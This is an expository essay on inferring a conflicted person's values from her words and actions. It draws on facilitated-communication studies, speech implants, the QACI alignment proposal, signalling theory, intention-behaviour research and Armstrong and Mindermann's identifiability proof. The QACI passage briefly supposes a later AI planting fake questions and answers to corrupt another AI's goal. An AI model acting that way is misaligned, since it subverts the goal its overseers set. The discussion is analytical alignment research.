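Facilitated communication shows that typed words may not be Ana's even when her own finger presses the keys, so looking at her body instead of the device doesn't settle whose words they are. In this method, a helper steadies the hand, wrist or elbow of a disabled person who can't speak, while the person types or points to letters. According to *Mixed Messages* (Stock, 2011), Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s for people with cerebral palsy, and later used it with autistic people. It became popular in the United States in the early 1990s, when people who had hardly ever spoken seemed to be typing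 fluent sentences.

Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested the method on the twelve clients of an autism programme who were best at it, along with nine of their helpers. They showed the clients pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. On some trials the helper couldn't see the client's picture, and on others the helper saw either the same picture or a different one. When the pictures were different, the only ones named correctly were those the helpers had seen.

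Stock describes a similar test by Hudson and colleagues in which a client and a helper heard questions through headphones. When they heard the same questions, 80 per cent of the typed answers were correct. When they heard different questions, none of the answers fitted the client's question, and 40 per cent fitted the helper's.

The helpers weren't cheating. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, reports that the helpers in Wheeler's study firmly believed in the method and that the researchers had expected to find at least some evidence for it. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, cites reports that helpers are usually surprised to learn that they wrote the messages themselves.

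Such mistakes can do great harm. *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a 1992 case in which a 16-year-old autistic girl appeared to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse. Lawyers asked Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, to test the method. He showed pictures to the girl and her helper separately, and they correctly named only objects that the helper had seen.

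Some evidence suggests that clients do contribute to the messages. Stock reports that Annie McDonald, one of Crossley's first clients, could spell out words that somebody had given her while her helper was away, and that an Australian court accepted her statements as her own. McDonald had cerebral palsy, an obvious physical reason why she might need help pointing. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) found that facilitated writing generally shows traces of both the client's style and the helper's, and calls the process co-creation. But the study's method can't show who contributed any particular sentence. A client might well influence the style of a message whose facts all came from the helper.

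In newer versions, the helper holds up a board of letters instead of touching the speller. *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020) recorded where users of such boards looked and pointed, and argued from their speed, accuracy and timing that they were choosing the letters themselves. This evidence is indirect, and a more direct test would give the speller information that the helper doesn't have. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method* (Schlosser, Howard and colleagues, 2026) found no studies of the newer methods that could establish authorship. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is now running blinded tests, which may provide better evidence. For now, there are good reasons to distrust messages produced by the older method, and little evidence either way about the newer ones.

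In Wheeler's study, the client's finger pressed the key, but the helper's knowledge determined which key. The researchers found this out by changing what each person knew and seeing whether the typing changed with it. A film of the client's hand wouldn't have revealed the helper's role. This test is better than looking at the body, but it can't be a complete account of speech, because what Ana mumbles in her sleep also depends on what is in her head, and she isn't telling anybody anything.

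The facilitated messages may not have been the helpers' speech either. A helper who sincerely tried only to steady the client's hand did not intend to tell anyone anything, so by Grice's test she didn't say what she typed. If the client didn't choose the words, nobody said them, even if the message was a criminal accusation against a man.

### Random answers that come out right

People can spell out a sentence without realising it. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow looked separately at how people produce sensible answers without meaning to and why they credit those answers to somebody else.

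They began by asking 64 Harvard students some yes-or-no questions and telling them to answer as randomly as they could. Twenty questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Random answers would be right about half the time, but the students were right on 82 per cent of the easy questions. Two smaller groups did much the same:

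| Who answered | Easy questions right | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard students | 82% | 54% |
| Students told to "flip a coin" in their heads, after a discussion of randomness | 64% | 48% |
| People waiting for trains in Boston | 90% | 49% |

In a second experiment, the researchers offered some students a chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. The offer made no detectable difference to how often these students were right, but it seems to have made them overconfident that their answers were random. They thought they had answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly, but they had actually answered 64 per cent correctly.

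The students were at least partly aware of what was happening. In the first experiment, they estimated that they had been right 70 per cent of the time overall, and the true figure was 74 per cent. So the results are stronger evidence that people find it hard to keep what they know out of their answers than that they fail to notice its influence.

The later experiments were closer to facilitated communication. A student rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner laid two fingers on top. The experimenter told the student to sense which key the partner wanted to press from tiny movements of the partner's fingers. But the partner was working for the researchers and heard only question numbers and prompts to answer through headphones. In the first of these experiments, 19 students got 87 per cent of the easy questions right. When asked who had influenced the answers, they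 gave the partner 36 per cent of the credit on average, and every student gave the partner some.

In the next experiment, students' beliefs about facilitated communication affected how much credit they gave the partner, but not how accurately they answered. Students who had watched a film promoting the technique gave the partner 41 per cent of the credit, while those who had watched a film debunking it gave 24 per cent. Those who saw the favourable film were also more likely to say they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger just before they pressed a key. In a final experiment, students who didn't touch the partner at all, and only tried to empathise, still gave the partner 32 per cent of the credit.

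These figures are easy to exaggerate. Most students thought they had more influence than the partner. It was also reasonable for them to give correct answers, since anyone guessing which key a partner wanted to press would expect the partner to know that a triangle has three sides. A student who guessed this way might fairly say that the partner had influenced the answer. But this doesn't explain the pulses, because the partner had no question to respond to.

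Wegner and colleagues think that people work out whether they are the author of an action partly from clues, such as whether they thought of it beforehand and whether somebody else could have done it. If that is right, whether you feel that you said something doesn't prove whether you did. The experiments directly demonstrate only that people can mistake their own actions for somebody else's, since the students gave away credit for answers that were entirely their own.

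Ana would be making the same mistake if she sincerely said the next morning that her craving had asked for the cigarette. She may have felt that way at eleven. But the students' sense of what they had done depended partly on whether a film had persuaded them that the partner could be responsible, and Ana's might similarly depend on how strongly she believes that cravings can take people over.

### Speech without a mouth

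If neither hands nor feelings reliably identify the speaker, brain activity might. Speech implants turn brain activity into text or sound for people who are paralysed. Most read the motor cortex, which sends commands to muscles such as those of the tongue and lips, and until recently they required users to attempt to speak. An attempt to speak looks like a promising candidate for the physical process that distinguishes a person's own utterances.

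In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people who had lost intelligible speech through a stroke or through ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. One of them could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words and, at other times, only imagined them. Each word produced a similar but weaker pattern of activity when imagined than when attempted. For one woman, a program correctly identified attempted words 98 per cent of the time and imagined words 73 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

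Because the patterns are so similar, an implant meant for attempted speech can pick up inner speech too. In all three people tested, a decoder trained only on attempted sentences did better than chance on imagined ones. A decoder trained on imagined speech worked in real time, though it got 26 to 54 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Some inner speech was picked up even when nobody had asked for it. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

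Activity in the speech areas of the motor cortex clearly includes words that a person doesn't intend to say. But the researchers couldn't read anyone's train of thought. When they asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

Kunz and colleagues also found a signal that separates attempted speech from imagined speech, which they call the motor-intent dimension. Let $a_w$ be the average pattern of activity when somebody attempts the word $w$, and $i_w$ the average pattern when they imagine it. With seven words, the dimension is the direction of

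$$m=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{w}a_w-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{w}i_w$$

Averaging over the words removes most of what distinguishes one word from another, and the subtraction leaves the difference between attempting and imagining speech. This difference was present in all four people, including the man who could move only his eyes. When the researchers removed it from the data, a program recognised the words about as well as before but was worse at telling whether the person had attempted or imagined them.

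This makes it possible to keep inner speech private. Kunz and colleagues trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence, and in tests on recorded data it mostly ignored them while still decoding attempted speech. For people who prefer to use inner speech because attempting to speak is tiring, they tried a lock that keeps the device silent until the user imagines a particular keyword. In a test with one participant, the device was right 98.75 per cent of the time about whether she had imagined the keyword.

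The experiments suggest that the motor-intent signal marks trying to speak rather than saying something. The participants produced it while attempting words from a screen, when they weren't telling anyone anything. An actor rehearsing alone would presumably produce it too. People can also say things without it. Somebody who unlocks the device with the keyword and then imagines the sentence "Please open the window" has asked for the window to be opened without trying to move their mouth.

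The keyword works like the transmit button on a two-way radio. The user and everyone around her understand that her words count as speech only after the keyword. Her imagined request is a request partly because of this shared understanding, which we couldn't discover from her motor cortex alone.

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that research on implants should look for signs of communicative intent, meaning the user's wish to convey the words to somebody. They describe speech as passing through stages in the brain, from concepts, through words and sounds, to commands for the muscles. Activity at the stages closest to muscle commands usually accompanies a deliberate attempt to speak. Conceptual activity also occurs when somebody watches a film or thinks privately, so it is a poorer guide to what they want to convey.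 However, they don't recommend relying only on the motor cortex, because some patients have damage there and because of findings like those of Kunz and colleagues. They also admit that the notion of communicative intent is still hazy.

Slips of the tongue are one reason for the haziness. Suppose Ana means to ask her friend for a lighter but says "cigarette". Her motor cortex sends the correct commands for saying "cigarette". An implant that read those commands perfectly would print that word, while one that read her concepts might print "lighter". We would ordinarily say that she said one thing and meant another, but a device can print only one of them, so its designers have to decide which of her intentions it should follow. They must also decide how far predictive software should finish her sentences. Wegner and colleagues note that some helpers in facilitated communication would complete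 a word once they thought they had the gist, and software that does this could make the same mistake.

An implant wouldn't help Ana's friend decide between her requests at noon and eleven either. If Ana spoke through an implant that she unlocked by imagining a keyword, she could unlock it at noon to ask for help and again at eleven to ask for a cigarette. The lock separates what she says from what she merely thinks, but the keyword opens it whatever her motive.

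### Finding an answer in a model of the world

One could choose a single channel in advance and define it mathematically, instead of looking for a natural boundary around speech. The Question-Answer Counterfactual Interval (QACI), a proposal for giving an AI its goal, takes this approach. A person receives a question as a computer file and, some time later, leaves an answer in another file. The AI's goal then depends on the answer the person would have given to a different question. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* (2023) sets out a mathematical version that they believed included most of the critical details.

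To use the formula, the AI has to find both files in a physical model of the whole world. *the QACI alignment plan* lists this as a topic of its own, the blob location problem, where a blob is just a string of data of fixed length. It is difficult because a physical model describes particles and doesn't label any of them as Ana's answer. *QACI the problem of blob location* proposes three steps:

1. Find possible locations for the question $q$, the answer $r$ and the AI itself, $G$, and give each a probability. A location specifies how particular particles, for instance in a hard drive, encode the data.
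2. Keep only the combinations in which the question comes causally before the answer and the answer before the AI, written $q<r<G$.
3. Replace $q$ with a different question $q'$, and work out what answer $r'$ would have followed.

Suppose Ana's question is on her laptop and in a backup she made after answering. The AI might start by giving the laptop a probability of 60 per cent and the backup 40 per cent. The second step eliminates the backup because it was made after the answer, so the laptop's probability rises to 100 per cent. The AI can then model a different question on the laptop and calculate what Ana would have written. Researchers did something similar to test facilitated communication, except that they actually changed what one person saw and looked for a change in the typing.

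The search can go wrong by accident, if the AI picks a location where changing the data only produces garbage. Other agents, such as a later AI or even distant aliens, could also interfere by filling the world with fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones. The proposal tries to prevent this by accepting only answers that come before the first instance of the AI, which excludes anything the AI does later.

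QACI makes some large assumptions. It needs a physical model detailed enough to contain Ana and her laptop, and a reliable way to find a file in that model. One reader of the proposal asked for a concrete example of how its symbols relate to measurable things. QACI also assumes that there is a definite fact about what Ana would have written in reply to another question. This is easier to make sense of if a random quantum event selected the original question. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there would then be another branch of the world in which she received the other question. If she was bound to receive the original question, the AI has to model a change that physics wouldn't have produced.

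QACI also assumes that whatever is in the file is the person's answer. It doesn't need to find a channel that carries everything Ana ever says, because she has agreed to speak through this one for a limited time. But the cat could still type in the file unless somebody keeps it out of the room. And unlike June Ku's method, which tries to ascribe values to a brain directly, QACI relies on the part of Ana that types. If the question is what she wants to do about smoking, she might write at noon that she wants to stop, then delete that at eleven that night and write that she is happy as she is. If the interval ends at midnight, the AI will take the second version as her answer.

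## How much a statement of values tells us

Ana's friend knows that she said "I want to stop smoking" at noon, but has to decide how far to believe it. The friend can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a claim given new evidence. The size of the revision depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

The claim needs to be fairly definite. Let H be the claim that Ana would choose health over smoking if she thought it through calmly. Suppose the friend starts out thinking that H is as likely as not. If H is true, Ana would say "I want to stop" with probability 0.9. But plenty of contented smokers say the same thing to please a friend or cut short a lecture, so suppose she would say it with probability 0.6 even if H were false. Then

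$$P(H\mid\text{words})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}=0.6$$

Her words have raised the friend's probability for H only from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose instead that Ana hands over her cigarettes, which she would do with probability 0.5 if H were true and 0.1 if it were false. The same calculation gives 0.83. Even if H is true, Ana is less likely to hand over her cigarettes than to say that she wants to stop. But she is five times as likely to hand them over if H is true as if it is false, and only one and a half times as likely to say that she wants to stop.

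Ana's friend would have learned more if Ana had not answered that she wanted to stop. On these numbers, the probability of her not saying so is 0.1 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false, so her silence would have lowered the friend's estimate of the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.2. The absence of a statement can be strong evidence even when the statement itself is weak evidence because nearly everyone makes it.

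### Where the numbers come from

The 0.6 depends largely on social pressure, which varies with who is listening. Ana's doctor would expect almost any smoker to say they want to stop. If Ana would tell the doctor she wants to stop with probability 0.95 if H is true and 0.85 if it is false, the doctor should raise the probability of H only from 0.5 to 0.53. Ana's workmates, who smoke with her on their breaks, would rather she kept smoking. If she would tell them she wants to stop with probability 0.4 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, they should raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.8.

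Handing over the cigarettes is good evidence that a person wants to quit, because someone who was looking forward to smoking them would be less willing to give them up. But if there are two left in the packet and the shop next door is open, a contented smoker might hand them over almost as readily. If the probability of doing so is 0.5 for someone who wants to quit and 0.4 for a contented smoker, the gesture would raise the friend's estimate that the person wants to quit from 0.5 to only 0.56.

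The wording of a question also affects how much the answer tells us. Asking smokers "Would you like to stop?" encourages them to say yes. Asking "Would you stop if it meant six weeks of bad temper?" gives contented smokers an acceptable reason to say no, so a yes to that question is better evidence that a smoker wants to stop.

In a survey reported by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, 67.7 per cent of American adults who smoked in 2022 said they wanted to quit. The friend's numbers imply a similar figure, 75 per cent, for people like Ana. But the survey can't confirm the two probabilities separately. If half of all smokers would choose health on reflection, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 would give about the survey's total, but so would 0.70 and 0.65. In the first case Ana's words should raise the estimate to 0.70, and in the second only to 0.52. To find out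 which is right, we would need some other way of telling which smokers would choose health. VanFrank and colleagues also warn that people may have given the answers that sounded best.

### A speaker who wants something from the listener

A speaker who wants something may choose her words for their effect, and a listener who knows this will give them less weight. The friend has so far ignored this, treating Ana's words like a symptom that appears with fixed probabilities. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such a speaker can still convey to such a listener.

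Let $\theta$ be how much Ana values stopping, from 0 to 1. Before she speaks, her friend considers every value equally likely. After listening to her, the friend chooses a level of help $a$, where 0 means ignoring the subject and 1 means policing her every evening. The friend wants $a$ to equal $\theta$, while the part of Ana that speaks wants it to equal $\theta+0.1$, perhaps because it likes to look determined. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between $a$ and the level they wanted, and what Ana says affects these losses only through the friend's choice of $a$.

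Ana can't simply state the right number. If her friend believed whatever she reported, she would say 0.6 when her true value was 0.5. A friend who expected this would subtract 0.1, so Ana would add more, and the exaggeration would have no natural stopping point. Sobel and Crawford proved that, in any equilibrium, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the true value.

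Suppose there are two messages, "not much" and "a lot", and the speaker switches from one to the other at a cutoff $t$. On hearing "not much", the friend does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, $t/2$. On hearing "a lot", the friend chooses the middle of the upper one, $(1+t)/2$. A speaker exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between these responses, so the help she wants, $t+0.1$, must lie halfway between them:

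$$t+0.1=\frac12\left(\frac t2+\frac{1+t}2\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=0.3$$

A third message is impossible at this level of bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general rule for successive cutoffs when the bias is $b$:

$$\theta_{n+1}=2\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}+4b$$

Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it, here 0.4. Three intervals would have lengths of $L$, $L+0.4$ and $L+0.8$, which add up to more than 1 even if $L$ is zero, so three don't fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, two don't fit either, and the friend can learn nothing from talk alone.

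Two messages are still useful. If the friend had to guess without hearing from Ana, the average squared error would be about 0.083. With the two messages, it falls to about 0.031. "Not much" is the more precise message, since it places Ana between 0 and 0.3, while "a lot" places her anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The friend would therefore learn a good deal from "I'm not really trying to give up," because a speaker known to exaggerate is more informative when she admits to caring little.

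People who exaggerate can also make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy either one. The customer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better. In the example, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if Ana gains nothing by favouring one answer, her friend might learn more by asking which bothers her more, her health or the expense, than by asking how much each one bothers her.

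Sobel and Crawford's theorem is about two people, so applying it to a part of Ana that speaks for the rest is an extension. It assumes that the friend knows how large the bias is and that the speaking part knows $\theta$. Interpreter theorists doubt the second assumption, and if the speaking part is only guessing, Ana's words are even less informative. But Ana will have to face her friend tomorrow and may dislike lying. These give her reasons to be truthful that the model leaves out, so her words may convey more than it allows.

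*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008) offers some precedent for treating parts of a mind this way. It models a brain as two systems that differ in what information they have and how far ahead they look. The uninformed system imposes a rule that consuming more today requires working more today, instead of relying on reports from the other system. Ana might likewise allow herself a cigarette only after a run. A weak craving wouldn't be worth the run, so running would be evidence of a strong one, much as handing over the packet is evidence for her friend. In a variant where one thing is especially tempting, the best rule is a cap, such as two cigarettes a day. Both results come from a model based on findings in neuroscience, and they don't establish that the system that talks is biased, or by how much.

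### Whether people do what they intend

In hundreds of studies, psychologists have compared what people say they intend to do with what they later do. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses covering 465 studies. The average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intentions therefore accounted for about 18 per cent (0.42 squared) of the variation in what people did. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 in 92 studies of exercise.

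Part of this modest correlation arises because people tend to intend what they already do. When researchers took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. A friend who has watched Ana for a year could therefore, without asking her, predict much of what her stated intention predicts.

A correlation also can't show that intentions cause anything. To test that, experimenters have to change some people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 experiments that did this. Conner and Norman compared these results with those of two later reviews, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) on exercise and McDermott and colleagues (2016) on exercise and diet. The changes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

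| Review | Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Behaviour changed between a third and two thirds as much as intentions did, and the change in intentions may not have caused all of that. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions significantly, and behaviour in those still shifted by 0.20. A stop-smoking class might help Ana by teaching her to avoid the bar, even if it didn't make her want to stop any more than she already did.

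*Beyond the cross‐section* contrasts research of this kind with research that sorts people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Feil and colleagues sorted people this way in a 2023 meta-analysis of physical activity. The figures below are from 2 Minute Medicine's *There remains a significant intention behavior gap in physical activity* and add up to slightly more than 100 per cent.

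| | Intended to be active | Did not intend to be |
|---|---|---|
| Were active | 38.7% | 4.2% |
| Were not | 33.0% | 26.0% |

About 90 per cent of the active people had intended to be active, but so had 56 per cent of the inactive ones. These proportions are close to the 0.9 and 0.6 in Ana's example. Only about one in seven of the people without the intention were active, which also fits the point about silence. The comparison is loose, because Feil's group counted what people did, whereas H is about what Ana would choose on reflection. But it suggests that, at least for exercise, most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who mean to act and don't, rather than from people who act without meaning to.

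*From Intention to Enactment* found a smaller gap among 1,670 students, where 35.48 per cent of those who intended to exercise regularly did not. However, the students reported their own activity, so the study compares what they said they intended with what they said they did.

Some intentions predict behaviour much better than others, and stability matters most. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated 0.60 with behaviour among people whose intentions stayed fairly constant, and 0.27 among those whose intentions varied. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, add that intentions based on a person's own view of the consequences predict behaviour better than those based on social pressure. The friend should therefore consider whether Ana said the same thing last month, and whether she would have said it without pressure from others.

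Ana's long history of smoking makes her statement a less reliable forecast. Sheeran and Webb report that experience of an activity at first makes intentions steadier, and so more predictive, but that intentions predict the activity less well once it becomes automatic. Conner and Norman also found that experiments on attitudes changed behaviour more when people were trying to do more of something than when they were trying to do less. Giving up a habit of many years is hard both because the activity has become automatic and because the person is trying to do less of it.

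### Ethics professors, mice and electric shocks

People might be expected to live up to their moral opinions more reliably than to their plans to exercise. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study that compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked the professors for their moral opinions and for reports of their own behavior, and checked some of the answers against voting records and against replies to emails that appeared to come from students.

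The clearest difference was over meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Whether professors were ethicists therefore hardly helped to predict what they had eaten, although it helped considerably to predict what they would say about eating meat.

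The ethicists may still have been sincere. On a nine-point scale of moral badness, people can rate eating beef as slightly wrong, about as bad as being late for a meeting. Schwitzgebel has also suggested that people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by their own standards. If so, an ethicist who eats steak is right about her own values but doesn't try very hard to act on them.

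Other experiments have compared what people say they would do when faced with a moral choice with what they do when the consequences are real. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) offered participants up to £20, which they could keep only by letting another person receive painful electric shocks. About two thirds of the people who read a brief description of the choice said they would never allow a shock for money. Nearly everyone who made the choice with real money allowed a shock at least some of the time. In a second study, the hypothetical answers moved steadily closer to the real choices as the description became more detailed. Part of the gap apparently arose because the brief description left people imagining a different choice from the real one.

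Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) found a gap in the other direction. They showed participants two cages and said that five mice in one would soon get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock a single mouse in the other instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Eighty-four per cent pressed the button, but only 66 per cent of a separate group who imagined the set-up said they would. People's answers to a series of imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, also did not predict whether they pressed the button.

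Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied in 2019 that trolley dilemmas are better suited to studying how people think about such choices than to predicting what they will do. That is fair, and it is a reason for caution about using the answers as forecasts. Different people also faced the real and imagined versions of the choice, so the percentages measure how far words and conduct differ in a group, not how many individuals would contradict themselves.

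### Showing instead of stating

Descriptions are imperfect guides to what people want, so people may do better to show others through their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 Americans. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent saw only the person's choices and another saw only the instructions, and both tried to predict what the person would choose in 13 new pairs.

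The agent that saw the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the one that read the instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65 per cent, so both kinds of information helped, but not by much. Two well-selected choices helped as much as the written instructions.

Ellis and Huang also had an AI write instructions based on each person's first 13 choices. An agent that followed these instructions did about as well as one that saw the choices, so the gap wasn't due to a general weakness of words. The human instructions were much shorter and relied on words like "highest" and "chance", whereas the AI's were more likely to mention expected value. People also had little reason to exaggerate their taste for lotteries, since the agent would be choosing for them. So people can fail to convey what they want because they can't find the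 words, even without social pressure or inner conflict.

Choices worked better than statements for 46 per cent of people, worse for 28 per cent, and equally well for the rest. When people had to pick which agent would act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which isn't significantly above chance. Ana may therefore be wrong about what she wants and about whether her friend should go by what she says or what she does.

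Ellis and Huang checked both methods against further choices, which tilts the comparison towards choices in one respect. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so the switch violates standard decision theory. After having this explained to them, some people, including the statistician Leonard Savage, decide that one of their choices was a mistake. But if a person makes the same mistake in both halves of the experiment, an agent that copies it will look accurate. The advantage of choices was largest among people who often switched like this. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in cases of temptation or social pressure.

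Another difficulty is that people don't always make the same choice when asked again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to these repeated comparisons between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the patients were hard to compare.

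Some of this was probably inattention, but people also changed how they decided. Many came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, such as the number of children a patient had. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be tiredness, in which case we should prefer the earlier answers, or that people may have worked out what they cared about, in which case we should prefer the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so they conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons, which brings back the problems of self-report.

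Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, make use of statements without assuming that they are accurate. Their main example is how poor health affects retirement. Comparing healthy people with ill people could be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy leisure. Méango and colleagues therefore sort people by how likely they said they were to work if their health was good and if it was bad. Somebody who says 90 per cent in both cases is a different sort of person from somebody who says 90 and 10, even if both of them overstate their enthusiasm for work. They then compare the actual choices of healthy and ill people who gave the same answers:

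$$\mu(x)=\int E[D\mid X=x,\,P=p]\,dF(p)$$

Here $D$ is 1 if a person is out of work and 0 if not, $X$ is their health and $P$ is their set of answers. The inner term is the proportion out of work among people with health $x$ who gave answers $p$. The integral averages these proportions over the answers in the whole population, to estimate the proportion who would be out of work if everyone had health $x$. If the statements and the choices come from different people, the method gives only a range.

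In an American survey, people's forecasts implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their later behavior suggested a smaller effect, and a method combining the two gave results close to those from behavior alone. That method assumes that people's answers capture whatever else about them affects both their health and their decision to work.

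Ana's friend could use the idea by asking how likely Ana is to smoke at home, in a bar and after an argument. Ana's answers may all be too low, but the friend could still compare her with other smokers who gave similar answers to learn on which evenings she is likely to smoke.

### When words and conduct disagree

When people's conduct doesn't match their words, the mistake may be in either one, just as either thermometer may be faulty when two disagree by five degrees. FeldmanHall's participants may have been wrong about their values when they said they wouldn't take the money, or right about their values and weak when they took it. A reader who thinks it better to spare the five mice in Bostyn's study will probably think the participants' conduct was better than their words. In each case, the reader needs a view about what the people really valued before saying where the mistake was.

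Many gaps between what people say they value and what they do have innocent causes, such as forgetting. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24 per cent forgot when distracted. Forgetting doesn't show that they hadn't wanted to do it.

In the smoking survey, 53.3 per cent of smokers had tried to quit in the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had recently succeeded. Among those without a high school diploma, 64.3 per cent wanted to quit and 4.0 per cent had succeeded, compared with 67.8 and 16.8 per cent of those with a graduate degree. The estimates for small groups are rough, but the success rates differed about fourfold even though nearly the same share of each group said they wanted to quit. Differences in money, stress and access to treatment seem a more likely explanation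 than a difference in honesty.

If smokers who truly want to stop usually fail, then failing is weak evidence that somebody doesn't want to. Suppose Ana would ask for a cigarette on an evening like this with probability 0.8 if she truly wants to stop and 0.95 if she doesn't. Her request at eleven should then lower her friend's estimate that she wants to stop only slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.56. Months of smoking without any attempt to stop would lower it much further.

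Ana's words and conduct may also both accurately reflect what she wants at the time. By eleven, she may have changed her mind, or she may give the present extra weight, as in the discounting model. Her friend would then have no error to find, but would still have to choose whether to help her do what she wanted earlier or what she wants at eleven.

More evidence doesn't always settle what a person values, since different explanations can fit the same behavior. If nicotine patches helped Ana quit within a month, they might have let her do what she had wanted all along, or they might just have taken the pleasure out of smoking.

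## What must be assumed to read values off a divided person

Suppose Ana's friend had a complete record of what Ana has said and done, and a perfect forecast of what she would say and do in any situation, including those that will never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even this wouldn't settle whether she values her health above smoking. They wanted to know how a machine could learn people's goals by watching them, but their proof applies to any observer.

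### A goal and a planner

The proof needs three definitions. A policy, π, specifies what Ana would do in every situation. A reward function, R, is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for a goal, and it gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is the procedure that turns her goal into behaviour, including its errors. A goal and a planner together explain Ana's behaviour if

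$$p(R)=\pi$$

The friend knows the policy π and wants to find the goal R, but doesn't know the planner p either. This is like knowing the sum of two numbers and wanting to know one of them. For any policy and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that policy, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the same policy.

Take just two situations. At noon Ana can ask her friend to refuse her or keep quiet, and at eleven she can ask for a cigarette or go without. Here are three explanations of what she does:

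| | Ana's goal | Ana's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Perverse planner | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Weak-willed planner | 1 for whatever protects her health, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score, unless a cigarette is close, in which case it asks for one |

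Under all three explanations, Ana asks her friend at noon to refuse her and asks for a cigarette at eleven. But someone who wanted to help her get what she values would give her the cigarette if the first explanation were right and withhold it if the third were. If the second were right, they would try all day to make her do the opposite of whatever she was about to do. In a fourth explanation, Ana has no goal, and her planner is just a list of what she does. Alexander thought something like this was true of his blue-shooting robot.

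The discounting model fits the table in two places. The extra weight Ana gives the present belongs to her planner if it is a mistake, which makes her weak-willed, or to her goal if it is simply what she wants, in which case she may be planning perfectly.

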